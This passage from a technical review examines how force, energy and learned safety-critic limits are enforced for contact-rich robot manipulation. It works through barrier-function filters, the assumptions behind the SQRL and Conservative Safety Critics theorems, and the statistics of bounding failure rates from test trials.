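The ceiling holds only if the controller checks the distance between the arm and its target in every control cycle. If it clips only the displacement that the policy chooses ten times a second, a person could push the arm another 2 cm from its target between decisions, and the spring would then pull with 50 N.

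A designer can also cap the product of stiffness and distance. With a 20 N cap, the controller would allow 2 cm at 1,000 N/m and the full 3 cm at 667 N/m or less. The policy can still trade stiffness against distance, but the cap, like a force cut-off at 20 N, would also rule out some harmless pushes.

### What the ceiling leaves out

Impact forces can far exceed the ceiling. If the target of an ideal 1 kg mass with the usual damping jumps 3 cm ahead at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the mass reaches 0.43 m/s after about 1 cm. If it then hits a surface that behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the force peaks at about v√(mk), where m is the mass and v is its speed at contact. That is 43 N for a surface of 10,000 N/m and 137 N for one of 100,000 N/m, although the virtual spring never pulls with more than 30 N.

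Inertia can make the contact force overshoot even when the mass is already touching the surface. If the spring's pull jumps from 0 to 30 N, the mass sinks into the surface past its new resting point and rebounds. On the harder surface, the force would peak at about 54 N if the motors responded instantly. Real motors respond more slowly, so the overshoot should be smaller.

The shape of the contact can also multiply a steady force. A peg pushed with 30 N into a frictionless slot whose sides each slope 10 degrees from the direction of the push presses on each side with 86 N. The ceiling depends on accurate measurements and models. If the software underestimates the weight of the gripper and its load by half a kilogram, the arm presses down with about 5 N more than intended.

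The arm may touch something with its elbow instead of its tool. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (2022) was an early attempt to handle this in reinforcement learning. Its software compares the arm's momentum with the momentum the motors should have produced. If the unexplained torque at a joint exceeds 1.5 N·m, the controller stops holding the arm's posture against the contact, while the tool continues its task.

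In a whiteboard-wiping test, an unfamiliar black object caused a policy error, and the arm hit a plastic bottle. The contact force was about a third of the force with an ordinary variable impedance controller. The framework reacts only after a collision has begun, and its developers do not prove an upper limit on the force.

### A gain range the policy never receives

He and Deng separate what the controller enforces from what the policy learns. For each insertion task, an engineer supplies a force limit and a permitted range for the controller's gain. The policy receives the force limit but not the gain range or the friction between peg and hole, which varies from task to task.

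At each decision, the policy outputs small corrections to a planned path, a speed for the insertion and a number a between −1 and 1 that requests a gain. The controller first converts a into a gain between 1,400 and 1,700, then projects it into the permitted range:

K_req = 1,400 + 300 · (a + 1) / 2

K_proj = clip(K_req, K_min, K_max)

Here clip replaces a value below the lower limit with the lower limit and a value above the upper limit with the upper limit. The controller then restricts how fast the gain can change:

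K_t = clip( K_{t−1} + clip(K_proj − K_{t−1}, −rΔt, rΔt), K_min, K_max )

The rate r is 2,800 per second and Δt is a sixtieth of a second, so the gain can change by at most about 47 per decision. Suppose the permitted range is 1,500 to 1,600, the last gain was 1,510 and the policy outputs 1,680. The projection reduces this to 1,600, and the rate limit then reduces it to 1,557. If the policy outputs 1,680 again, the gain reaches 1,600 at the next decision.

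The outer clip comes last, so it guarantees that the gain stays within its range but can override the rate limit. If a new task moves the range from 1,400–1,500 to 1,600–1,700, the outer clip makes the gain jump by at least 100 at once.

Because the gain sets an acceleration, the stiffness in N/m also depends on the arm's effective mass at the tool. At a gain of 1,550, an effective mass of 2 kg gives a stiffness of 3,100 N/m, and 3 kg gives 4,650 N/m. The effective mass changes with the arm's posture, so a fixed gain range doesn't give a fixed stiffness range. The gain range also doesn't limit how far the target can move ahead of a jammed peg. An engineer therefore can't calculate a force ceiling from the gain range alone.

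Only training encourages the policy to respect the force limit, through reward penalties that grow as the force along the hole approaches that limit. A separate guard ends the episode at 75 N, more than eight times the highest force limit used in training, but He and Deng included it only to stop unrealistic simulations.

### How well the policy kept to the force limit

He and Deng tested the system in a simulation of an arm inserting a peg 30 mm into a hole tilted by 17 degrees. An attempt counted as a success only if the peg reached its final position and both the force and the gain stayed within their limits throughout. They trained each learned system five times from different random starting points. The table compares their system with an otherwise identical one that does not receive the force limit, and with a controller that keeps the gain at the middle of the permitted range.

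| Test condition | Policy given the force limit | Policy not given it | Fixed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training conditions | 85.8% | 82.4% | 50.1% |
| Force limit of 7.5 N or less, with high friction | 72.3% | 66.6% | 19.3% |
| Tightest training limit, 6.5 N | 36.9% | 3.1% | Not tested |
| Contact 25% softer | 94.8% | 92.7% | 34.6% |
| Contact 25% stiffer | 32.5% | 29.3% | 0.7% |
| Friction above the training range | 14.9% | 15.8% | 0% |
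| All shifts combined | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the training conditions, the full system completed 96.5 per cent of insertions, and at least 10.7 per cent of attempts exceeded the force limit. When the limit was 6.5 N, most attempts exceeded it. When the contact was a quarter stiffer, two thirds of attempts failed. By construction, the gain stayed within its range in all these tests, including those with no successes.

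Giving the policy the force limit as an input helps most clearly at 6.5 N. Without this input, the policy advances the peg at nearly the same speed whatever the limit. But the 6.5 N test used only one friction value and one gain range, and across all training conditions the difference between the two systems was small and inconclusive.

A third learned system received the gain range instead of the force limit. It had the highest average success rate, 89.3 per cent, which He and Deng attribute to its uniform caution. The differences between their system and the learned systems were not statistically significant. With only five training runs, even a difference in the same direction in every run would arise by chance one time in sixteen.

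They also tested whether the policy needs to adjust the gain. They kept the trained policy's motion commands but replaced its gain request with a constant 1,550, which the controller projected as usual. Success fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. A constant request with projection therefore provides most of the benefit.

Fixing the gain at the middle of each range, by contrast, lowered success by 14 percentage points in the hardest conditions. This difference is surprising because the two substitutes apply similar gains. The fixed gains are 1,450, 1,550 and 1,650, while the constant request produces 1,500, 1,550 and 1,600. Either a gain difference of about 3 per cent has a large effect in this task, or the estimate of 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 26) is too high.

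All of these results depend on information that a real robot would have to estimate. The simulator supplied the exact position of the hole and the force between peg and hole. A wrist sensor would also pick up noise and the gripper's inertia.

### Barrier functions

A controller can clip a gain because it sets the gain directly. Speed, energy and force also depend on the arm's motion and surroundings. To limit these, engineers can use a control barrier function h, which is positive when the system is safely within its limit and zero at the limit. A filter allows only commands for which

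dh/dt ≥ −γ · h

where γ is a positive constant. The system may approach its limit, but ever more slowly, and at the limit it may not go any further. If the policy's command fails the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that passes.

For kinetic energy E with a limit of E_max, h is E_max − E and the condition becomes

dE/dt ≤ γ · (E_max − E)

Suppose the kinetic energy limit is 0.3 J and γ is 10 per second. An arm with 0.1 J may gain energy at up to 2 W, and an arm with 0.29 J at up to 0.1 W. An arm at 0.3 J may gain none.

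In *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026) state that an arm that starts within the kinetic energy limit stays within it as long as the motors can always carry out a command that satisfies the safety condition, the filtered command varies smoothly enough, and the condition holds for the arm's real dynamics. Those dynamics include outside forces, because a person pushing the arm can add energy.

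The filter requires no information about how the policy works. *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (2024) presents this as an advantage for learned controllers, since engineers can add the filter without retraining the controllers.

Contact makes the conditions harder to meet. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues explain that the equations of motion change abruptly when an arm goes from free motion to impact, sticking or sliding. A single barrier function often stops being valid at these changes, so designers may need a different one for each type of contact.

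### ContactRL's energy shield

*ContactRL* (2025) limits the robot's kinetic energy before contact, which avoids the need to model the contact. Its robot, a UR3e arm with a two-finger gripper, picks up small objects such as screws from a person's open palm. A policy trained with SAC chooses each gripper movement. Training rewards gentle contact and penalises force above 50 N.

On the real robot, a barrier-function shield checks each velocity command from the policy against

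½ · m · v² ≤ 0.30 J

where m is 0.93 kg. This is the same as a speed limit of 0.80 m/s. If a command is faster, the shield scales it down without changing its direction. The calculation needs a value for the mass and a robot that follows its velocity commands accurately. It needs no force sensor and no model of the hand.

The developers ran 360 handovers with 12 people and five objects. The force on the palm, measured at the robot's wrist, stayed below 10 N in every trial and below 7 N in 95 per cent of them. Object shape and the direction of approach both significantly affected the peak force, although the degrees of freedom in that analysis correspond to 8 participants, not 12.

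These handovers don't show how much the shield contributed, because the developers didn't repeat them without it. The participants had also been told to act cautiously, and some moved their hands to help the robot. In 30 separate reaching tests, only half of the robot's movements ended within 1 cm of the target. The developers attribute this imprecision partly to the shield suppressing small corrections.

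### From an energy limit to a force limit

The developers argue that the energy limit implicitly keeps the force below 50 N, because force depends on how fast momentum changes. But that rate depends on how quickly the hand stops the gripper, which the energy limit doesn't determine. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, treats the body part as a spring and estimates the peak force as

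F = v · √(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

Here k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. The table uses the shield's top speed and its robot mass of 0.93 kg, with a hand mass of 0.5 kg, as in ContactRL's simulation. ISO/TS 15066 gives the hand a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. The lower stiffness represents a much softer contact.

| Stiffness of the contact | Peak force, hand free to move | Peak force, hand held in place |
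|---|---|---|
| 10,000 N/m | 46 N | 77 N |
| 75,000 N/m | 125 N | 212 N |

The shield guarantees the energy limit but not the force limit, and in three of the four cases it would allow more than 50 N. Under the same model, a 10 N peak on a free hand with a stiffness of 75,000 N/m corresponds to contact at about 0.06 m/s, less than a tenth of the shield's speed limit. The forces in the handovers were therefore probably low mostly because the policy's approach was gentle and the participants were careful.

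*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, explains why the two columns differ. A free hand moves away and absorbs only part of the robot's energy. The more cautious assumption is that the body part can't move and must absorb all of the energy.

The robot's effective mass is also uncertain. The shield uses 0.93 kg, which is close to the weight of the gripper alone, but the arm's moving links add to the effective mass. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as half the mass of the moving parts. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) criticises this estimate as often far too high, because the true value depends on the arm's posture. With an effective mass of 3 kg, the arm would have 0.97 J of kinetic energy at the shield's top speed, more than three times the stated limit. The peak force would rise by about 15 per cent for a free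 hand and 80 per cent for one held in place.

An energy limit also does not limit the force of steady pressing, since an arm at rest has no kinetic energy. Zanella and colleagues showed this with a Franka arm moving into a soft object, in one trial with the filter and one without. A limit of 0.25 J lowered the first force peak from 13.4 to 10.3 N, but the arm then pressed with about 9 N in both trials.

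The steady ceiling and the energy limit therefore complement each other. If the virtual spring pushes with a constant force F_s while the arm hits a fixed surface with energy E, and nothing absorbs energy, the force peaks at

F = F_s + √(F_s² + 2kE)

If a robot arm pushes with a steady 10 N on a hand that is held in place and has a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, the arm's kinetic energy at contact must be at most 0.01 J to keep the peak force from exceeding 50 N. For an effective mass of 0.93 kg, this limits the speed to about 0.15 m/s. Designers can therefore guarantee a force limit without trusting the policy, provided they know upper bounds for the arm's effective mass and the stiffness of whatever it might hit.

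Limiting a robot's total kinetic energy slows it down. Zanella and colleagues reduce this slowdown by limiting only the energy of motion towards the expected contact. With a limit of 0.05 J, their arm reached 0.56 m/s in a reaching task, compared with 0.14 m/s when the same limit applied to all of its kinetic energy and 0.61 m/s without a filter. The method requires the direction of contact to be known, which is not the case when an arm feels its way through an unfamiliar maze.

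### The case against variable impedance

According to ContactRL, variable impedance lacks a formal force guarantee, depends on the person's hand, and usually needs retuning for each object or participant.

Neither variable impedance alone nor ContactRL's policy without its shield has a guarantee. ContactRL's developers compare a learned policy that has a safety filter with an impedance controller that has none, but engineers could add a filter to both. The arm in Zanella and colleagues' experiments also used impedance control, though with fixed stiffness. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) combines variable impedance with the speed limits that the specification implies. Capping stiffness and distance also gives a formal limit on steady force, regardless of the hand's properties.

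The shield's energy limit doesn't depend on the person's hand, but the resulting force also does, as the table shows. A variable impedance controller may well need retuning, but ContactRL doesn't test this. Its experiments compare the policy with CPO and a Lagrangian method, and not with a variable impedance controller.

Filters can even limit the force itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Guarding Force*, added a barrier function to a compliant controller on a UR3e, the same type of arm that ContactRL used. Their filter starts from an assumed surface stiffness K_p and uses a force sensor to track how the real force departs from that assumption. It allows only motions for which

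K_p · v + drift + margin ≤ l · (F_max − F)

Here v is the speed into the surface and F is the measured force. The drift is the estimated rate at which the real force is departing from the assumed one, and the margin covers errors in that estimate. With the values from the tests, K_p = 200 N/m, l = 10 per second and a force limit of 5 N, an arm pressing with 3 N could advance at up to 0.1 m/s if the drift and margin were zero.

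The arm pressed on a spring, a sponge and a combination of the two, with force limits of 3 to 5 N. The filter kept the force within the limit even though the spring's surface was 11 mm from its assumed position. The same controller without the filter exceeded the limit.

This shows that compliant control can enforce a force limit, but the proof has demanding conditions. The barrier acts only once contact has begun, and the proof assumes a known bound on how abruptly the real force can depart from the assumed one. Springs and sponges are much easier cases than a rigid wall, which could easily break that bound. At 0.1 m/s, the force on a surface of 100,000 N/m would rise by 200 N in 20 ms if the arm kept its speed, and Wang and colleagues' controller received new measurements only every 20 ms.

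Barrier functions can also protect a compliant arm by limiting its joint positions and velocities rather than its contact force. Lawan, Han and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions*, while an impedance controller adapts to unknown dynamics. They prove that the arm stays within the limits and support the result with simulations.

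A force barrier that anticipates contact needs a contact model. Lee, Kim and Sloth (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics*, use a simplified one to predict the force one step ahead and filter commands that would push it over the limit. In four simulated tasks, small prediction errors still let the force slightly exceed the limit. A hopping robot, for example, exceeded its limit by 0.9 per cent with the filter and 7.8 per cent without it.

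Lee and colleagues then added a fixed safety margin to the predicted force, which removed every violation in the four tasks. They prove that the limit holds if the margin is at least as large as the prediction error. They had no formula for the largest possible error, so they estimated it from simulated trials near the force limit. The guarantee therefore applies to a real robot only if those trials included errors as large as any the robot will encounter.

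## What the safety-critic theorems prove

Lee and colleagues' force filter keeps the force within its limit only if the safety margin covers the largest prediction error. Theorems about safety critics likewise prove that a robot's risk stays below a limit if the critic, the training data and the task meet certain assumptions. Their value for a real arm depends on how closely those assumptions hold.

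### The SQRL theorem

Srinivasan and colleagues set out to prove that every policy SQRL produces while learning its target task has a discounted probability of failure below the risk threshold ε:

E[ Σ γ_risk^t · c_t ] < ε

The filter accepts only actions that score below ε. If the scores are exact, the risk in any state is the average score of the actions the robot might take there, so it is also below ε.

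This works only if the scores are accurate for the policy in use. SQRL trains its critic on the filtered policies used in pre-training, but the policy then changes as it learns the target task. An action may have scored low only because the earlier policy acted safely afterwards. The theorem makes four assumptions to deal with this and other difficulties.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
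| Exact critic | For every state and action the robot meets, the score is the true discounted probability of failure |
| No small risks | The chance that an action leads straight to a failure is either zero or greater than ε |
| Coverage | The pre-training data cover all the states and actions met in the target task |
| A safe action | In every safe state, some action has a chance of leading to another safe state |

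Ruling out small risks protects against a change of policy. If every action that could cause an immediate failure scores above ε, the filter removes all such actions, whatever the policy would do next.

As published, however, the assumption is slightly too weak, because the proof omits a discount. With SQRL's default threshold of 0.1 and discount of 0.7, a push with a 12 per cent chance of immediate failure meets the assumption but scores only 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084, so the filter accepts it. That score was correct if the earlier policy always retreated after such a push. But a new policy that pushes at every step has a true discounted risk of 0.22 and fails in 92 per cent of 20-step episodes.

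The proof can be repaired by assuming that the chance of failure is either zero or above ε/γ_risk, which is 14.3 per cent here. The assumptions then imply more than the theorem states, because the filter removes every action that could cause an immediate failure. As long as at least one action always passes the filter, the robot never fails.

### The assumptions in contact tasks

Contact forces vary a little from one push to the next, which makes small risks hard to avoid. Suppose an arm has a 20 N limit and the peak force of each push varies around its intended value with a standard deviation of 1 N. A push intended to peak at 18 N exceeds the limit 2.3 per cent of the time. Any push with an intended peak below about 18.9 N has a risk above zero but below 14.3 per cent, so it breaks the assumption. Most pushes in an ordinary contact task are of this kind.

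A critic can't be exact if its inputs leave out something that affects the risk. Zhang and colleagues' critic, which receives only the wrench, can't always distinguish a wall from a loose obstacle, however much data it trains on. Srinivasan and colleagues also define the true risk under the pre-training dynamics, so a critic that was exact for a simulated maze would no longer be exact on a real arm with different friction, even if the arm encountered only familiar wrenches and actions.

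No finite data set contains every possible wrench and action, so in practice coverage requires the network to interpolate well between examples. SRL-VIC's offline data contain only 185 violations, from moves that started near six points in one maze. Further training on the task fills some of the gaps, but only after the arm has encountered the unfamiliar situations and possibly exceeded the force limit.

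The assumption that a safe action exists can fail when a peg jams. Suppose the peg is wedged at a turn, the measured force is 19 N, and any movement that could free the peg would first push the force above the 20 N limit. If relaxing the virtual spring lowers the force, standing still is safe, although the arm never finishes its task. But if friction keeps the force at 19 N and the readings have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 N, even standing still breaks the limit at about 16 per cent of steps.

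Taken literally, the assumption still holds in this case, because standing still usually leads to another safe state. But the proof requires a stronger condition, that some action scores below ε. Standing still scores at least 0.7 × 0.16 ≈ 0.11, which is above the threshold, so the filter rejects every action. SQRL then takes the action with the lowest score, and the theorem does not bound the risk of that action.

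### SQRL's measured failure rates

Srinivasan and colleagues say they make the four assumptions only for the analysis, not in their experiments. In simulation, their robot fell into the lava in about 1 per cent of episodes while learning the navigation task. A four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5 per cent of the time, roughly a third as often as one trained without a safety critic. A robot hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it less often with their method than with any other method tested, but a hand trained without a safety critic did the task better.

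These results include failures, which the repaired assumptions rule out, so at least one assumption did not hold. The navigation task, for example, added random noise to the robot's movements, which makes small risks likely near the edge of the lava.

The inequality alone also allows much worse results than these, because small risks repeated at every step can make failure almost certain while the discounted risk stays below 0.1. The low failure rates are evidence that the training worked well in these tasks, but the theorem does little to explain them.

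### A critic trained to overestimate

Bharadhwaj and colleagues do not assume an exact critic. Their method, Conservative Safety Critics, trains the critic to overestimate risk by adding a term to the usual squared loss:

α · ( E_data[ Q_C ] − E_policy[ Q_C ] ) + ½ · E_data[ ( Q_C − target )² ]

Q_C is the risk score. Training minimises the whole expression, so the added term lowers the scores of actions in the data and raises those of actions that the current policy would choose. The two effects cancel where these actions coincide. An action that the policy favours but the data rarely contain gets a higher risk score.

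If the critic could store a separate score for each action in a state, the score that minimises this loss would be

Q_C = target + α · ( p_policy / p_data − 1 )

where p_policy and p_data are the probabilities of the action under the current policy and in the data. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, an action that makes up 20 per cent of the data and 30 per cent of the policy's choices scores 0.25 too high. One that makes up 20 per cent of the data and 10 per cent of the policy's choices scores 0.25 too low. The method therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's choices, but it can underestimate the risk of a particular action.

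The robot uses the critic to filter actions by resampling. It draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest score. The threshold an action should meet changes during training:

threshold = (1 − γ) · (χ − V̂_C)

Here χ is the permitted probability of failure and V̂_C is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.05 and a recent failure rate of 3 per cent, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate is above χ, the threshold is negative, so no score between 0 and 1 can meet it. The robot then takes the lowest-scoring action anyway.

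Choosing the lowest of 100 scores favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates, which counteracts the critic's deliberate overestimate. If all 100 actions are equally risky and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest score will be about 0.125 too low on average.

### The bound, term by term

The main theorem limits the probability of failure after each policy update. With high probability,

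V_C(new policy) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

| Term | What it represents |
|---|---|
| χ | The permitted probability of failure |
| ζ | The error in estimating the previous policy's failure rate, which shrinks with more data |
| Δ/(1 − γ) | A deduction for overestimating risk, where Δ is the average overestimate |
| √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)² | An allowance for the change of policy |

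In the last term, δ limits how far one update can change the policy's action probabilities, and ε_C measures how much the new policy's choice of actions, compared with the old policy's, can change the risk in any single state.

The last term grows rapidly with the discount factor γ. With δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.01, it is about 0.13 at γ = 0.9 and about 14 at γ = 0.99. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound at γ = 0.99 is uninformative unless the deduction offsets this term.

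Bharadhwaj and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 in their experiments, so the last term was about 1,400 times ε_C. Keeping it below 0.05 would require ε_C to be below 0.00004. If ε_C were 0.01, δ would have to be about 80,000 times smaller to meet the same limit, and the policy would hardly change from one update to the next.

Overestimating risk could in principle cancel the last term. But the proof guarantees only that ε_C is at most 2, and at γ = 0.99 cancelling a term that large requires Δ to be above 28. A critic whose scores lie between 0 and 1 can't overestimate risk by that much. Even if ε_C were only 0.01, Δ would have to be 0.14. If the scores themselves were 0.14 too high, they would far exceed a threshold of 0.0002, and the filter would reject almost every action.

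The researchers note that a large overestimate could leave the robot searching forever for an acceptable action, so they stop the search after 100 draws. Because the robot then acts without meeting the threshold, they acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is inaccurate.

It is also unclear whether the theorem bounds the probability of failure in an episode. The main text describes V_C as that probability, but the proof uses an inequality from CPO that applies to discounted costs. At γ = 0.99, a certain failure at the end of a 500-step episode has a discounted cost of only 0.007.

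A further theorem states that if χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t during training, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the amount of data. Four times as much training would at most double the limit on failures. But the limit also contains the square root of the number of states times the number of actions, and both numbers are infinite for a robot arm, whose forces and movements vary continuously.

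### Failures with the limit set to zero

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tasks, including two in which an arm pushes a block. In those two, failure meant toppling the block or moving it out of bounds, rather than using too much force. The method reduced failure rates during training by up to half compared with earlier safe-exploration methods and usually earned similar or higher rewards.

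The robots still failed quite often when the researchers set χ to zero. The researchers attribute this mainly to errors in the critic early in training, which their theory can't account for precisely. They add that limiting the probability of failure doesn't make the number of failures zero. That explains failures under any positive limit, but a true probability of zero allows none. Failures remain possible with χ at zero because the other terms in the bound need not be zero.

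Average failure rates fell below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes, a third of the 1,500 in each SRL-VIC training run. Failures in that time could do a lot of damage to a real arm. Adding 1,000 labelled transitions before training greatly reduced failures in a car navigation task, which supports the explanation that many failures happen because the critic has seen too little data.

### Recovery RL and SRL-VIC

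Thananjeyan and colleagues claim less for Recovery RL and give no formal theorem. They write that the recovery mechanism will protect the robot from likely violations if the critic is correct and the recovery policy's actions lower the estimated risk.

Either condition can fail on its own, as the experiments illustrate. On the surgical robot, the critic missed every collision. In object extraction, most violations happened while the recovery policy was already in control. Lowering the risk is also not always enough, because a recovery action that reduces the probability of a violation from 0.9 to 0.8 meets the condition as worded but leaves the robot likely to violate its constraint.

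For stronger guarantees, the Recovery RL paper cites earlier work that assumes known dynamics and an invariant safe set, a region in which the controller can always keep the robot. The paper states that Recovery RL would have similar theoretical properties under those assumptions. But the designers of an arm that must move through an unfamiliar maze can't calculate such a region in advance, because they don't know where the walls are or how hard the loose obstacles will resist.

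The SRL-VIC paper describes its results as a good trade-off between completing the task and "safety guarantee", but it gives no theorem or proof. In the results section, the phrase refers to the ratio of successes to violations, a measure of how safely the system performed in tests.

The argument behind SQRL's theorem would not provide a useful guarantee for SRL-VIC either. With the published threshold of 0.7, even a perfect critic would ensure only that each accepted action had a discounted violation probability of at most 0.7. The recovery policy's actions don't have to meet even that limit.

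### How the theorems can still help designers

Theorems with unrealistic assumptions are arguably still useful because they identify the errors that matter. The SQRL analysis gives engineers specific things to check, such as whether the robot meets states missing from the training data or situations in which the critic rates every action as unsafe. The bound for Conservative Safety Critics shows why large policy updates are dangerous and why errors matter more when the critic predicts over a longer horizon.

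The theorems also support using a pessimistic critic, one that errs toward overestimating risk. This may stop the arm from making a useful push, but underestimating risk may let it break something. Designers who know the critic's largest possible error can choose a threshold that prevents such damage.

*Safe Score Matching* considers a critic that predicts the worst future value of h, the amount by which the system exceeds its limit. It proves that if the critic's error is never greater than e, any action with a predicted value of −e or less is safe, meaning that some way of continuing stays within the limit. For an arm with a 20 N limit and a critic accurate to within 3 N, the filter should accept only actions with a predicted worst force of 17 N or less.

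This proof assumes the error bound and a deterministic system. It shows how designers can use such a bound but gives no method for obtaining one. The researchers say it is hard to know in general when such a bound holds, and they used no margin in their own experiments.

### Weaker assumptions

Several results from 2025 and 2026 weaken some of these assumptions. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) tightens the constraints to allow for learning errors. In its analysis, a small error weakens the safety guarantee without destroying it, because safety degrades in proportion to the error ε. The constant of proportionality is (1 + β)/(1 − β), where β is a constant of the barrier function. At β = 0.9, it is 19. The analysis covers only the versions trained by supervised learning or with expert guidance, not the one trained by reinforcement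 learning.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for an exact critic. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that already satisfies the cost limit. It also learns a model of the dynamics and tracks the model's uncertainty. The critic estimates the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy, and adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain.

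At each step, the robot adds this estimate, discounted to the start of the episode, to the cost it has already incurred. If the total reaches the limit d, the cautious policy takes over. For example, with a limit of 1 and a past cost of 0.6, the robot can take an action with a discounted estimate of 0.3, because the total is 0.9. If greater uncertainty raises the estimate to 0.5, the total becomes 1.1 and the cautious policy takes over. The robot therefore switches to the cautious policy in unfamiliar situations instead of relying on the critic to extrapolate correctly.

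Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER satisfies the constraint in every training episode. Here δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The constraint limits the expected discounted cost, so the actual cost of an individual episode can still exceed the limit. They leave high-probability limits on particular states to future work.

In return, the proof requires a model with reliable uncertainty estimates, and dynamics and costs that change smoothly at rates no greater than known constants. A yes-or-no violation cost doesn't qualify because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the force limit. A graded cost could qualify, but rigid contact would still be difficult because the constants would have to be very large. On a surface with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, moving the arm 1 mm changes the force by 100 N.

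The charge for uncertainty can also be very large. The proof multiplies the model's uncertainty by

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/σ

where C depends on the largest possible cost and a bound on the model class, n is the number of state variables, β sets how wide a range of models to consider, and σ is the size of the random noise. With nine state variables and γ = 0.99, λ is 396 · C · β/σ. With a charge this large, the cautious policy would probably stay in control until the model was very accurate.

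In experiments, SOOPER nevertheless satisfied its constraints throughout training in all five tasks that tested transfer to changed dynamics. It also learned directly on a real remote-controlled race car that had to avoid tyres. Over five training runs on the car, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward while keeping the measured cost within the limit. None of these tasks involved controlling contact force. In SRL-VIC's maze, the cautious policy might be to keep the arm soft and take short steps, since that policy wouldn't need to reach the exit, but nobody has tested this.

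*FAITH* (2026) addresses states in which no action is safe. Its filter looks for a safe action when the learned critic indicates that one exists, and otherwise prioritizes reducing harm. The controller of a jammed arm would then still have a sensible objective. *FAITH* describes its critic as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate, because the approximation has errors and discounting can change the value the critic learns.

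*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the filter's threshold while the robot is running, according to how far successive safety estimates differ. This limits the average rate of actions that the learned safety function classes as unsafe, but not actual failures. A critic that consistently missed a certain kind of collision could therefore meet the guarantee while the robot kept colliding.

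*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) derives its bound from a sample of complete test runs of the system, so the bound requires no assumptions about the critic's accuracy.

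## What tests can show about a learned critic

Engineers can test the whole system to find out how often a trained critic will fail, which they can't learn from proofs that assume an exact critic. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs and how the testers chose them.

### Turning trials into a limit

Suppose a policy breaks the force limit in a share p of runs. The chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

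p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large n, the limit is close to 3/n. SRL-VIC's 100 simulated runs without a violation are therefore compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3 per cent. Its six successes out of six on the real arm are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent.

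If some runs fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is the rate at which there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. Bresa's two violations in 200 runs give a limit of 3.1 per cent, about the same as no violations in 100 runs.

The limit applies to one fixed policy, so it no longer applies if the critic or the policy keeps learning after the tests. Testers also have to choose the policy before they see its test results. If they test ten policies 20 times each, and every policy fails 5 per cent of the time, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one passes all 20 tests.

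The trials must also be independent. ContactRL's 360 handovers, all with forces well below 50 N, would put the upper limit at 0.8 per cent if each handover were independent. But only 12 people took part. If the risk depended mainly on the person, the handovers would amount to little more than 12 independent trials, which would put the limit at 22 per cent.

### One policy or the whole method

Most papers claim that a method works, not just that one policy trained with it does. An engineer who uses the method for a new task has to train a new policy, which may be much worse than the published one.

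In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained the same safety filter five times, changing only the random starting weights. Each filter protected a simulated car that had to overtake another while avoiding oncoming traffic. In 50 test drives per filter, the violation rates were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 22 per cent, compared with 46 per cent without a filter. If all five filters were equally safe, differences this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments.

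Each training run therefore counts as one trial of the method. In the energy-limited study, Zhang and colleagues recorded 300 maze runs without a force violation, using three trained policies. These runs are strong evidence about those three policies, but they represent only three trials of the training method. Even if all three policies were perfectly safe, the formula with n = 3 would give an upper limit of 63 per cent on the share of future training runs that produce an unsafe policy. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take 59 training runs, all producing safe policies. At SRL-VIC's average of 14.5 hours each, these would take about 36 days on one computer.

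Comparisons between methods need even more data. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited five widely used benchmarks in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* On one of them, LIBERO, most of the reported improvements could not be shown to be statistically significant. The benchmarks measure task success, and violations are usually much rarer than successes. If one policy causes violations in 1 per cent of runs and another in 2 per cent, testers would need about 2,300 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

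### Measuring calibration

Counting violations tests the whole system, but the critic's scores can also be tested on their own by checking their calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines a model as well calibrated when the probability it gives an outcome matches how often that outcome happens in the long run. If a well-calibrated critic gives each of 200 pushes a score of 0.1, about 20 should end in a violation.

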